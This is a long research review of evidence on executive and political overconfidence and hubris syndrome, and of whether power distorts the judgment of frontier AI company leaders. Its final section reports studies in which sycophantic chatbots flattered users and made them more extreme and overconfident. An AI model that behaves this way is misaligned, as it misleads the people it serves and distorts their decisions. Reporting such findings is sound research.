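In Moore and Healy's terms, the option rule measures overestimation. Overprecision should have the opposite effect, because an option is worth more when the share price might swing widely, and someone who is too sure of the future price expects smaller swings. The rule therefore can't show whether chief executives share the excessive certainty that Friedman found among military officers.

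### Spending and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate used the rule to test the prediction that overconfident chief executives' investment spending follows their companies' cash flow more closely than other executives' does. Their data covered 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Ignoring interest, an executive who judges returns accurately stops investing when one more dollar would bring back exactly a dollar. If she overrates returns by 25%, she continues until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents, because she expects it to bring back a dollar. She will overspend if the company has the cash. If it would have to issue new shares, she holds back, because she thinks investors would pay too little for them.

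In the main estimate, executives who kept options late invested about 23 cents more of each additional dollar of cash flow than other executives. Two variants gave 16 and 17 cents. Under the rule about keeping an option until its last year, the effect was clear only in the fifth of companies most dependent on issuing shares, where it was about 50 cents. These figures show that investment follows cash flow, not that executives invest too much. In a variant of the model, an executive who overrates her company's existing assets more than its new projects invests too little.

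The evidence on acquisitions is closer to a test of bad judgment. *Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company. So if an ordinary executive has a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one has about a 15.5% chance. The difference was largest when the target was in another line of business and the buyer could pay without raising outside money.

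When an overconfident executive announced a deal, the buyer's shares fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, those are losses of $90 million and $12 million. Investors can misjudge deals, but they had no obvious reason to react more harshly to these executives unless they thought the executives were paying too much.

Overconfident executives also seem less likely to delegate deals, according to NC State's account of a study of 3,690 merger and acquisition announcements. Their decisions about delegating also depended less on features of the deal and the company than other executives' decisions did. This resembles the laboratory finding that people who feel powerful give less weight to advice, but these researchers measured confidence, not power.

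### Other reasons to keep options

An executive might keep her options because she knows good news that investors don't. Malmendier and Tate compared 182 options that executives had kept with the alternative of cashing in and buying the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. About half did worse than the index, and the average gain from keeping them was roughly 4 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of about 20. Their conclusion that the executives did not beat the market is a little too strong, since 4 points a year is a good return if it is real, though options are riskier than an index fund and should earn more.

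Better evidence against inside information comes from the executives who kept options late and lost money on at least one of them. They probably had no reliable private knowledge, yet their spending followed cash flow about as closely as that of the whole group (24 cents against 23).

A taste for risk is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an executive who enjoys gambling might keep her options even if she judged the company's prospects accurately. Malmendier and Tate reply that an executive who liked risk would also be happy to borrow, so her spending would depend less on cash. This reply is convincing for investment but less so for acquisitions, since an executive who likes risk might well buy more companies. However, a taste for risk doesn't explain why investors disliked the deals so much.

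Malmendier and Tate also consider other reasons an executive might keep options so long. A wish to delay tax wouldn't explain why her company's spending follows its cash flow. Inertia also seems unlikely, because more than 68% of the executives who kept an option to its last year had made other trades in their own holdings during the previous two years.

### Powerful positions and extreme results

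The option studies measure what an executive seems to believe, while *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, measures how much power she holds. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if she had founded the company, if she was the only manager on the board, or if she was also chair and either held the title of president or had no president or chief operating officer under her. Their data cover 1992 to 1999 for 336 companies in the 1998 Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue.

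Their prediction doesn't assume that power changes how a chief executive thinks. Suppose three executives each estimate what a project is worth, and each is typically $30 million too high or too low. If their errors are independent and the company uses the average, it is typically wrong by about $17 million. If one of them decides alone, it is typically wrong by $30 million. A company where one executive decides will therefore have more large successes and failures, even if its executives' judgment is no worse.

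The results fit this prediction. After allowing for the market, the standard deviation of average monthly returns was 1.4 percentage points among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives, twice that of the fifth with the least powerful. Having a founder as chief executive made the most difference, with monthly returns about 18.5% further above or below what the market would predict. Having no other manager on the board added about 4.6%, and concentrating titles in the chief executive had no clear effect. The founder result is relevant to frontier AI because founders still run several of the leading companies.

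Adams and colleagues found that a chief executive's power affected the variability of returns almost only in industries that give managers a lot of discretion, such as industrial machinery. It made little difference in industries such as oil refining and electricity supply, where regulation, heavy equipment or similar products limit what any manager can do.

Adams and colleagues found no sign that powerful executives produced worse results on average. But they chose companies that were large in 1998 and studied their earlier years, so a company that a founder had ruined in 1995 would not be in the data. They point out that this makes the spread of results look smaller than it was. It also makes the average look better, especially for the riskiest companies.

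Extreme results might also have come first, if boards give executives more power after a great success or in a crisis. For the measure based on managers on the board, Adams and colleagues found that increases in power predicted extreme results over the next two years, but extreme results did not predict increases in power. For founders, they relied on the fact that some had died before the study began and so could not be chief executive. This made the estimated effect about four times larger, enough to nearly double the usual volatility of a company's shares, which is hard to believe. Companies whose founders have died tend to be old and steady, and adjusting for a company's age may not remove the whole difference.

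### Subprime lenders and banks

Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle (2012), in *CEO Power and Risk Taking*, studied subprime mortgages, the loans to people with poor credit records that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They compared American companies that specialised in these loans with matched companies that did not, and found that powerful chief executives were associated with excessively risky lending.

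This is one of the few company studies in which much of the harm fell on outsiders. But because it starts with companies that had already chosen subprime lending, it shows how common powerful executives were among them, not how likely a powerful executive was to choose that business. If only a few lenders in a hundred took it up, powerful executives could be twice as common among them as among other lenders and still almost always stay out of it.

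Studies of banks in general have found the opposite. Pathan reported in 2009 that powerful chief executives of American bank holding companies used their control of the board to reduce risk, and Victoravich and colleagues reported something similar in 2011. A chief executive can't spread her career over many companies as shareholders can spread their money, so she may choose safety if she has the power to decide. Later studies of acquisitions also found that market reactions varied less when the executives were powerful.

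Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and Tong (2015) offer a way to reconcile these results in *How do powerful CEOs view corporate risk-taking?* They measured a chief executive's power by her share of the top executives' total pay, using more than 12,000 observations from 1992 to 2012. Chief executives with relatively little power avoided risk, but beyond a certain point, greater power was associated with riskier strategies. They suggest that a chief executive with that much power no longer has to compromise with her colleagues.

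A curve like this can fit almost any earlier result, depending on where a study's executives lie on it, so it needs testing on new data. Pay is also a doubtful measure of power. A company may pay its chief executive far more than her colleagues because she is hard to replace.

### Recent success and press praise

Hayward and Hambrick (1997), in *Explaining the premiums paid for large acquisitions*, came closer to asking whether circumstances make an executive overconfident. They studied the premium in 106 large acquisitions, or how much more the buyer paid than the target's market value. The premium was higher when the buyer had recently done well, when the press had recently praised its chief executive, and when she scored higher on a measure of self-importance. A composite of all three was also associated with higher premiums. These links were stronger when the board was less independent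 of her. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average.

If a target is worth $1 billion on the stock market, a buyer that pays a 50% premium instead of 30% spends an extra $200 million. It can recover that money only by making the combined business that much more valuable.

Hayward and Hambrick's findings fit the idea that executives become overconfident when things go well, since the success and praise came before the purchase. But good results also give a company more cash and a higher share price, so it can afford to pay more. Journalists may also praise executives who were already bold, in which case the coverage would reflect their boldness, and they would have paid the same premium without it.

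Praise may also affect executives by putting pressure on them rather than by making them proud. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2015) describes celebrity as having both benefits and drawbacks, and warns newly famous executives about the pressures it brings. An executive with a reputation to protect might overpay for an acquisition because she fears looking like a failure. This would resemble Renshon's finding that people who feared losing status kept investing in a failing project.

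*The dark and bright sides of hubris* describes how the Royal Bank of Scotland bought the much larger National Westminster Bank and made a great success of the merger. A few years later, it entered a bidding contest for another bank, a purchase that made less sense as the price rose. Excessive confidence is a plausible motive, but the Royal Bank might also reasonably have tried again because its earlier takeover, which was also bold, had worked.

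### Overconfidence and innovation

Overconfidence in executives may have some benefits. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) found that between 1993 and 2003 overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects, spent more on innovation, obtained more patents and more frequently cited ones, and achieved more innovation for each dollar of research spending. In an earlier version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) found this advantage only in innovative industries, and found that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, profits or market value.

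Economists who followed 290 large companies from 1980 to 1994 found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35% rise in patents, weighted by how often others cited them. Comparing a company before and after the arrival gives better evidence than comparing different companies, because much about the company stays the same. But Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, found that patents increased after changes of chief executive in general, so part of the rise may come from having someone new.

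Patents also measure only the benefits of boldness, and only those that a company can claim as its own. An executive who launches more products may produce more good ones and more dangerous ones, but patent counts don't measure the danger. For a technology whose accidents could harm people outside the company, these studies therefore can't show whether boldness does more good than harm.

Studies that pool earlier research mostly find that a chief executive's overconfidence doesn't hurt the company itself. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022) combined 199 studies, and its results contradict the common belief that overconfident chief executives hurt performance. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found a positive link between the two, which was stronger in more assertive and less collectivist cultures. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025),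 in *Governance beyond borders*, examined how the link varies between countries.

The option rule may explain some of this positive link. An option can be deep in the money only if the share price has risen a lot, so executives at struggling companies can rarely be classified as overconfident. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared only executives who had at least two such options. Without this restriction, a study partly measures whether the company was already doing well.

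A company can also do well under an executive with poor judgment. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* cites a study in which overconfident executives forecast their own companies' earnings less accurately. Shareholders may gain from an executive's errors if those errors mostly lead her to try things that others wrongly avoid, but her estimates of how likely an accident is will still be unreliable.

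### Change over a tenure

The usual measures can hardly show whether executives become more confident in office. Under the rule about keeping an option until its last year, executives who ever did so count as overconfident in every year of the data, including the years before they did it. Under the main rule, once executives count as overconfident, they do so in all later years. Malmendier and Tate designed the measures this way to capture a lasting trait.

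Some of their figures do look like growth. Executives with no earlier late exercise kept an option past the fifth-year threshold 32% of the time, and those with one earlier late exercise did so 64% of the time. Keeping options and seeing the price rise may teach people to do it again, but the same pattern would appear if nobody changed. Suppose 40 of 100 executives keep any given option 80% of the time, and the other 60 keep it 20% of the time. We would expect 32 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 to keep their first option. If those 44 then face the same choice with a new option, we would expect 28 of them, or 64%, to keep it, because most of them were the type to do so from the start.

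Studies of position face a different obstacle, which is that an executive's position rarely changes from one year to the next. In about 80% of the yearly records that Adams and colleagues used, none of their three measures of power had changed by the following year, and founder status had changed in only 1%. Most of their evidence therefore compares executives who had a lot of power throughout with others who had less.

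In Malmendier and Tate's data, the correlation between each measure of overconfidence and being chief executive, president and chair all at once was between −0.06 and 0.13. If power generally made people overconfident, executives who held all three titles should have been more likely to keep their stock options, so these weak correlations are some evidence against a strong effect of formal power. They are not decisive, because everyone in the data was already running a large company, and any effect of power might come mostly earlier in a career.

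Selection plays some part in how confident chief executives are. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* cites research showing that they are more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general public, and boards may choose them partly for these traits.

Suppose a chief executive buys three rivals in her sixth year, just after the board has made her its chair. If she made the deals because she has always been bold, she probably also held her stock options until late in their terms when she ran a division. If the new position explains the deals, she may have wanted them for years and only now have nobody to stop her. She should then handle her own money as she always has. If power has changed her, she should start keeping options she would once have cashed in, even when her company's prospects are no better than before.

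Researchers could look for these patterns because American companies report on their highest-paid executives as well as the chief executive, and many chief executives spent years in that group before their promotion. As with politicians, researchers would need a comparison group, such as colleagues who weren't promoted, because a general rise in share prices makes everyone's unexercised options more valuable.

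## Biographical case studies and hubris syndrome

Company records rarely show what an executive was like before she had power, but biographies often do. David Owen, a neurologist who became Britain's foreign secretary in the 1970s, used biographies and his own knowledge of politicians to argue that high office changes some people's personalities. He called this hubris syndrome, after the ancient Greek word for insolent pride. According to *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on his website, he set out the idea in a 2006 article and then in books, including *In Sickness and In Power* (2008). In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a study in the medical journal *Brain* of American presidents and British prime ministers from the previous 100 years.

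Owen's claim goes much further than the laboratory finding that feeling powerful might make someone bolder for a few minutes. He describes leaders who, over several years, stop listening to advice, lose touch with reality and neglect practical details. A dam's director with the syndrome would dismiss the engineer's warning and feel sure that history would prove her right.

### The fourteen symptoms

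Owen uses "syndrome" to mean a set of symptoms that occur together more often than apart. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011), he matched the 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome to the personality disorders in DSM-IV, the edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders then in use.

| | Symptom | Matching disorder in DSM-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the world mainly as a place to use power and seek glory | Narcissistic |
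| 2 | Tends to do things that improve their image | Narcissistic |
| 3 | Cares too much about image and presentation | Narcissistic |
| 4 | Talks about their work like a messiah | Narcissistic |
| 5 | Sees their own interests and the nation's or organisation's as identical | None |
| 6 | Uses the third person or the royal "we" | None |
| 7 | Has too much confidence in their own judgment and contempt for advice | Narcissistic |
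| 8 | Believes they can achieve almost anything | Narcissistic |
| 9 | Feels answerable to history or God, not to colleagues or the public | Narcissistic |
| 10 | Is certain that history or God will vindicate them | None |
| 11 | Loses contact with reality, often while becoming isolated | Antisocial |
| 12 | Is restless, reckless and impulsive | None |
| 13 | Lets the moral rightness of a plan outweigh practicality, cost and results | None |
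| 14 | Fails because overconfidence led them to neglect the details | Histrionic |

Seven symptoms of hubris syndrome match narcissistic personality disorder, one matches antisocial personality disorder, and one matches histrionic personality disorder. At least one of the five symptoms that Owen calls unique to the syndrome is not. Symptom 12 is very close to impulsiveness and reckless disregard for safety, which DSM-IV lists among the signs of antisocial personality disorder.

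A leader must have at least three of the 14 symptoms to receive the diagnosis, including at least one of the five that Owen calls unique. She must have held substantial power for some time before the symptoms appeared, and they should usually fade after she loses it. Owen, quoted in The Psychologist, confined the syndrome to people with no mental illness and previously "normal" personalities. He also excluded anyone with a history of depression, because it is hard to recognise the manic phases of bipolar disorder from a biography.

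Three symptoms out of 14 is a low bar. If raters wrongly credited each symptom to one leader in ten at random, about 13% of ordinary leaders would be credited with three or more symptoms, including one unique to the syndrome. Requiring that the symptoms appear in office would remove some of these false cases, but the raters would have to judge that from the same biographies.

### Five leaders and one case in detail

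Owen and Davidson diagnosed hubris syndrome in five leaders. The Independent names the four British ones as David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. George W. Bush was the only definite American case, according to *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?* (Jarrett, 2009). About 35 people served as US president or British prime minister over that century, so roughly one in seven received the diagnosis. That is close to the 13% in the invented example, but the similarity doesn't show that any of the five diagnoses is wrong.

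Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major were among the leaders who did not develop the syndrome. Owen also describes an intermediate group, including Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, who had hubristic traits but not the syndrome.

Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, shows how the criteria work. Owen dates the change in him to the Kosovo war of 1999, when one of President Clinton's staff said that Blair had "sprinkled too much adrenaline on his cornflakes". Jarrett reports that Owen and Davidson saw clear signs of the syndrome in Blair's constant travel and exaggerated speeches, which fit symptoms 12 and 4. They also cited his remark about the Iraq war that, for a believer, judgment is "made by God as well", which seems to fit symptom 9. Owen has criticised him for going to war without enough planning for the aftermath, which would be symptom 14. These four symptoms,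 one of them supposedly unique to the syndrome, are enough to meet the criteria.

The evidence for each symptom is weaker than it looks. Prime ministers travel a great deal during wars, so Blair's travel is weak evidence of hubris. Symptom 9 is feeling answerable to God and not to the public, but when Blair spoke of God's judgment, he said that other people judge too. The poor planning involved two governments and their armed forces, so it is hard to trace to one man's personality.

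Owen's account of the syndrome's course is also hard to test. He says only that it "tends to fade" after leaders lose power. Blair's and Bush's cases are both compatible with this, and it is hard to imagine one that would not be. In his speech, Owen said that Blair seemed just as carried away three years after leaving office as he had been in it, which suggests either that the effects of power can last or that Blair had always been like this. Bush's hubris began to cool when the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly, so failure may have mattered more than losing power.

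Owen contrasts Blair with Clinton, who stayed cautious throughout the Kosovo war, and illustrates the contrast with a television play by Peter Morgan. Clinton had been in office four years longer and led a much more powerful country. If power alone caused hubris syndrome, he should have been more likely to develop it, so any effect of power must depend heavily on the person.

### Testing the method

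Owen and Davidson knew how each leader's career had ended, which could have affected how they interpreted the earlier years. Symptom 14 requires something to have gone wrong, so a leader who neglected the details but was lucky would not have this symptom, even though her judgment of risk would be just as poor.

In 1937, after winning re-election with 61% of the vote, Roosevelt asked Congress to raise the number of Supreme Court judges from 9 to 15, because the Court kept striking down his economic programme. The Senate rejected the bill by 70 votes to 20. People have usually blamed hubris for the plan, but the writer Jeff Shesol argued in 2010 that it was a reasoned response to a deadlock that many Americans thought had to end. If the bill had passed, historians might have described the same confidence as boldness.

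Owen thinks Roosevelt misjudged the Senate partly because of the death in 1936 of Louis Howe, an adviser who freely told him when his ideas were stupid. Owen finds similar advisers in other leaders' careers. Andrew Bonar Law left Lloyd George's cabinet in 1921, a year before Lloyd George fell, and William Whitelaw left Thatcher's two years before her own MPs removed her. But losing a frank adviser would make a leader's decisions worse even if the leader's personality stayed the same, so the pattern supports an explanation based on the leader's situation at least as much as one based on a syndrome. Even to show that the situation matters, researchers would need to count the leaders who lost such an adviser and did not go wrong.

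Biographers also select their material. An author who has to explain why a leader fell will look for early signs of arrogance, so a reader who rates the leader's arrogance from the biography is partly rating the author's explanation. Owen also draws on his own experience, which makes him better informed but less detached. He led an opposition party while Thatcher was prime minister, and he met Blair several times between 1998 and 2003. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely has asked whether the most telling insights come from Owen the doctor or Owen the politician.

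Owen and Davidson also chose the criteria themselves, and Owen had developed the idea largely by watching Bush and Blair, so the list of symptoms will naturally fit those two. A fairer test would apply the list to other leaders.

Owen and Davidson also did not rate a comparison group without power. Headteachers, surgeons and defeated candidates may also talk about themselves grandly and ignore advice, and if they do so as often as prime ministers, the symptoms have little to do with power. In a better test, several people would rate letters and diaries that politicians wrote before and after taking office, and others by politicians who never reached top office, with names, dates and outcomes removed.

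The syndrome is even harder to establish in companies. Owen said in his speech that John Browne, a former chief executive of the oil company BP, began to show features of it, and that cost-cutting on safety helped create a climate of collective hubris before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A reckless leader might inflict this kind of harm on outsiders. But Browne had left three years before the explosion, so a diagnosis of him can't explain the accident without evidence of how his attitudes survived in the company.

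### Two psychiatrists' assessments

Gerald Russell, the psychiatrist who first described bulimia nervosa, reviewed Owen's proposal in 2011. Owen's website quotes Russell's conclusion that Owen had made important contributions but that the syndrome might need refinement before the official manuals could accept it. Russell objected that the list of symptoms was long and none was essential, so two people could receive the diagnosis without sharing a symptom. He considered Bush and Blair too recent to judge and used Lloyd George and Richard Nixon as examples instead.

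Nixon's case shows how uncertain the diagnosis is. Russell thought there was strong evidence of the syndrome in Nixon, especially after his re-election, but Owen and Davidson did not classify him as a definite case. Nixon also suffered from depression and drank too much, which should have excluded him under Owen's own rule.

Russell proposed a shorter definition, which requires that the person be in power and behave in a way that leads to unwise, risky decisions that harm the people they represent. He also thought the behaviour might be an excessive reaction to stress, such as a threat of war, in someone whose personality already leaned that way. His definition is easier to apply but more prone to hindsight bias, because the rater has to decide whether the leader's decisions were unwise. He insisted on keeping this judgment separate from politics, but an opponent of the Iraq war will find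 that much harder than a supporter will.

In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) argued that hubris syndrome should be officially recognized as a diagnosis. He followed five steps that the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed in 1970 for deciding whether a diagnosis is valid.

1. **Describe the condition clearly.** This step is partly complete. Selten praises Owen and Davidson's description but finds some of the symptoms too complex, and 12 of the 14 concern grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance. His own version requires grandiosity plus impulsiveness, irresponsibility, recklessness or lack of planning, all of which must appear or greatly increase after the person gains power or overwhelming success.
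2. **Find laboratory evidence.** Selten cites studies of leaders' language, which are suggestive at best.
3. **Separate it from other disorders.** Nobody has done this for narcissistic personality disorder, which is the most similar. Selten expects the syndrome to start later in life, but he wants researchers to test this.
4. **Follow people over time.** Selten knows of no systematic study. Anecdotes suggest that the lack of self-criticism often persists, which fits Blair's case better than it fits Owen's definition.
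5. **Look for it in families.** Selten thinks this step is of little use, because usually only one member of a family gains great power.

So one of the five steps is partly complete, and the evidence for a second is thin. Selten concludes there is enough reason to consider including the syndrome, but by his own standard it seems too early. Even agreement between raters is unproven, since leaders with the syndrome are unlikely to sit through interviews with several psychiatrists. He suggests following very successful young politicians and business people who agree to take part, which would also help to distinguish changes caused by power from traits that leaders already had.

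The third step may be the hardest, because narcissistic personality disorder usually starts by early adulthood but is not always stable. Owen himself cites research in which only 46 to 50% of patients still had it at follow-up, while 4 of 20 people who had not met the criteria at first did so later. A condition that appears in middle age and then fades could therefore still be ordinary narcissism.

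Hubris syndrome is in neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Some critics think it belongs in neither, because an out-of-control leader is a political problem, not a medical one. Dennis Tourish, who studies leadership, likewise argues that researchers focus too much on the pathology of business leaders and overlook how organisations encourage hubris, according to Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026).

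Finding a cause in the brain would strengthen the medical case, but the suggestions so far are speculative. Owen points to an experiment on 35 people with Parkinson's disease. Patients given a placebo released dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward if they believed it had a 75% chance of being a real drug. He wonders whether the high expectations that come with power have a similar effect. The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins suggests that politicians' chronic stress impairs the prefrontal cortex, which is important for making decisions. This resembles Jordan's explanation of why people with insecure power took more risk. If Robbins is right, the cause would be the strain of the job rather than the pleasure of power.

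### Changes in leaders' language

Language can provide a more objective measure, because transcripts survive from every year of a leader's career and hindsight does not affect word counts. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2014) compared speech by Thatcher and Blair with speech by Major, who did not receive the diagnosis. Owen was one of the researchers. Blair used the words "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on. Thatcher and Blair also used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did.

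That second finding is weak evidence of an acquired change, because the ratio was higher throughout their time in office than at any point in Major's. A difference present from the start could be a difference between people. The study also compared only three speakers, and Owen had already diagnosed two of them, so almost any contrast between those two and Major could be mistaken for a sign of hubris.

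Repeated measurements of the same person are more useful. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, counted "I" and "we" in 454 unscripted parliamentary replies by four Hungarian prime ministers. They also counted verb endings, because Hungarian speakers often drop the pronoun and mark the person on the verb.

| Prime minister and term | "We" as share of first-person pronouns | Pronouns counted | "We" as share of first-person verbs |
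|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 57 | 32% |
| Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 31% | 58 | 32% |
| Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 26 | 30% |
| Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 84 | 45% |
| Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 38% | 42 | 36% |
| Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 203 | 46% |
| Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 229 | 40% |

Both men who served more than one term said "we" more in their second term, by a margin too large to be chance. But Gyurcsány's first-term figure is based on about six uses of "we", and Orbán spent the eight years before his second term in opposition, so he may have changed while out of office. A re-elected prime minister also has a record to defend, and "we built the road" is a normal way to talk about a government's work.

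Orbán's use of "we" did not rise again in his third term. Magyari and colleagues take this as a sign that his hubris had stayed at its peak, but only a fall would have clearly counted against their interpretation. They also note that high-status people generally say "we" more, which other researchers have read as a sign of concern for the group. Telling whether "we" reflects arrogance or concern therefore requires independent evidence of how the speaker behaves.

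The evidence on chief executives has a similar problem with labels. In *Linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith found consistent differences between the speech of hubristic and non-hubristic executives. They chose the first group from people whom both academic articles and the media had described as hubristic, and the second from rankings of successful, popular or admired leaders. The comparison is therefore partly between executives who failed and executives who did well, and people talk differently when their company is in trouble.

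The samples are also small. Akstinaite's doctoral dataset, *Use of linguistic markers in the identification and analysis*, covers six hubristic and five non-hubristic chief executives, with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 words each. A feature of language with no connection to hubris has a 1 in 231 chance of perfectly separating groups of these sizes. If researchers checked 100 unrelated features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 35%. *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* describes later work that trained computers to tell the two kinds of speech apart. A program trained on speech labelled this way may learn to recognise either hubris or companies in trouble.

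*Linguistic Markers of Destructive Leadership* (Sadler-Smith, Cojuharenco and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern to the earlier research on chief executives. It compared Donald Trump with Kamala Harris, and Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, with Omar Ishrak of the medical device company Medtronic. The two leaders it labelled destructive said "I" more than "we". Destructive leadership is a broader category than hubris, so the studies don't contradict each other outright. But Sadler-Smith and Akstinaite worked on both, and they treat hubristic leadership as a form of destructive leadership. If "we" can be a sign of hubristic leadership and "I" a sign of destructive leadership, a board could not use either word to tell whether its chief executive's judgment was getting worse.

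### Diagnosis from a distance

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. More than a thousand said he was not, and Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule. The rule allows psychiatrists to talk to the public about mental health in general, but not to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

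The rule exists because public behaviour can mislead. Politicians perform for an audience, and a doctor who watches them on television can't ask questions or rule out other explanations. A wrong diagnosis could damage someone's career, and doctors' political views could affect their judgment. People who want exceptions reply that years of speeches and decisions may reveal more than an hour's interview, and that doctors should warn the public about a dangerous leader.

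The rule binds only the association's members, so it does not apply to Owen, and hubris syndrome is not an official diagnosis. But the reasons behind the rule apply just as well. According to Jarrett, Owen and Davidson warned against "premature, uncritical, dissemination of labels", but their study covered Thatcher, Blair and Bush, who were all alive when it was published. Selten named no living leaders, to avoid a libel case.

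People who oversee a leader can act on the leader's conduct without a diagnosis. A dam's board, for example, can check its own records to see whether the director has overruled her engineers more often since her appointment, whether her estimates of danger have proved too low, and whether the people who used to disagree with her have left.

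## Evidence on the leaders who direct frontier AI

No published study appears to have measured how power affects the people who direct frontier AI. Nobody seems to have compared AI executives' certainty with the facts, as Friedman did with military officers, or tested their judgment before and after they took charge. Interviews with several of them go back more than a decade, so researchers could try the software described in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* on their speech. However, the software might flag a leader as hubristic when the company is only in trouble.

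The closest evidence on the leaders of frontier AI companies is a passage in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could make AI companies more careful. It describes the industry's founders as overconfident and optimistic, but the evidence concerns founders of technology start-ups in general, who take risks partly because of how investors finance them. The case that power distorts AI leaders' judgment therefore rests on inference from studies of students, legislators and heads of other companies. That inference is stronger if AI leaders work under the conditions that research links to larger effects of power.

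### Conditions that might strengthen the effects

| Condition | Heads of AI companies in 2026 | Senior officials in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real control over resources | Documented | Documented for President Trump |
| Secure position | Not documented, and there are signs of insecurity | Fixed term, but political support can change |
| Long tenure | Documented for some | Nearly six years in two terms for Trump |
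| Success and praise | Documented, along with heavy criticism | Not documented for decisions about AI |
| Deferential staff | Not documented, and some staff dissent openly | Not documented |

The heads of the leading AI companies control things that other people want. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *How to think about the AI gods* (2026), VandeHei draws on the journalist Kevin Roose's book about the industry and credits Sam Altman with raising enormous sums and taking OpenAI from a nonprofit to the verge of a stock market listing.

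Demis Hassabis has less independence, because he sold DeepMind to Google. His title is unclear from press reports. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) called him the chair in October, while IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) called him the chief executive in December. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful predicts boldness better than holding power does, but nobody has measured how powerful any of these men feel.

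These leaders' positions look less secure than their wealth suggests. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, has sued Altman. VandeHei describes Hassabis as racing to catch up with two men who have a big head start. It is hard to predict how this insecurity affects their judgment, because Maner's and Jordan's experiments on insecure power found opposite effects.

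Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010, Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021. All three have served long enough to meet Owen's loose condition for hubris syndrome that a leader must have held power for some time. But Malmendier and Tate could not tell from their data whether executives become more confident over a tenure, so long service is the condition with the weakest evidence.

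Hayward and Hambrick found that executives paid more for acquisitions after a run of success and praise, and the leaders of frontier AI have had both. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and VandeHei calls him, Altman and Amodei the three most important architects of modern AI. But these leaders also received a lot of hostile coverage in 2026, and no study shows how people respond to praise and hostility at the same time.

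Some staff at these companies do not defer to their leaders. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

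Leaders can also hear less criticism because their critics resign. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, applies Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (staying to change it). Suppose 20 of 100 researchers strongly disagree with their chief executive and 10 of them resign. The share who disagree falls from 20% to 11%, and the chief executive will hear less criticism although nobody has changed their mind. Some who leave also stand to lose money if they speak out. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Others may have signed and said nothing, so the public record probably undercounts disagreement.

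There is less evidence about officials. Trump commands the executive branch and cannot run for a third term, but we can infer little from this about who contradicts him on AI. The closest academic work, Magonyi's *From narcissism to hubristic leadership* (2026), examines Trump alongside Carlos Ghosn, who ran Nissan, and Richard Fuld, who ran the bank Lehman Brothers when it collapsed. It covers behaviour during business turbulence, not decisions about AI, and it can't show how common the pattern is because it selected leaders famous for their egos.

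### Flattering AI advice

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a behavior researchers call sycophancy, so a leader can get flattery from a chatbot even if his staff argue with him. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves further above average on desirable traits. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them were biased.

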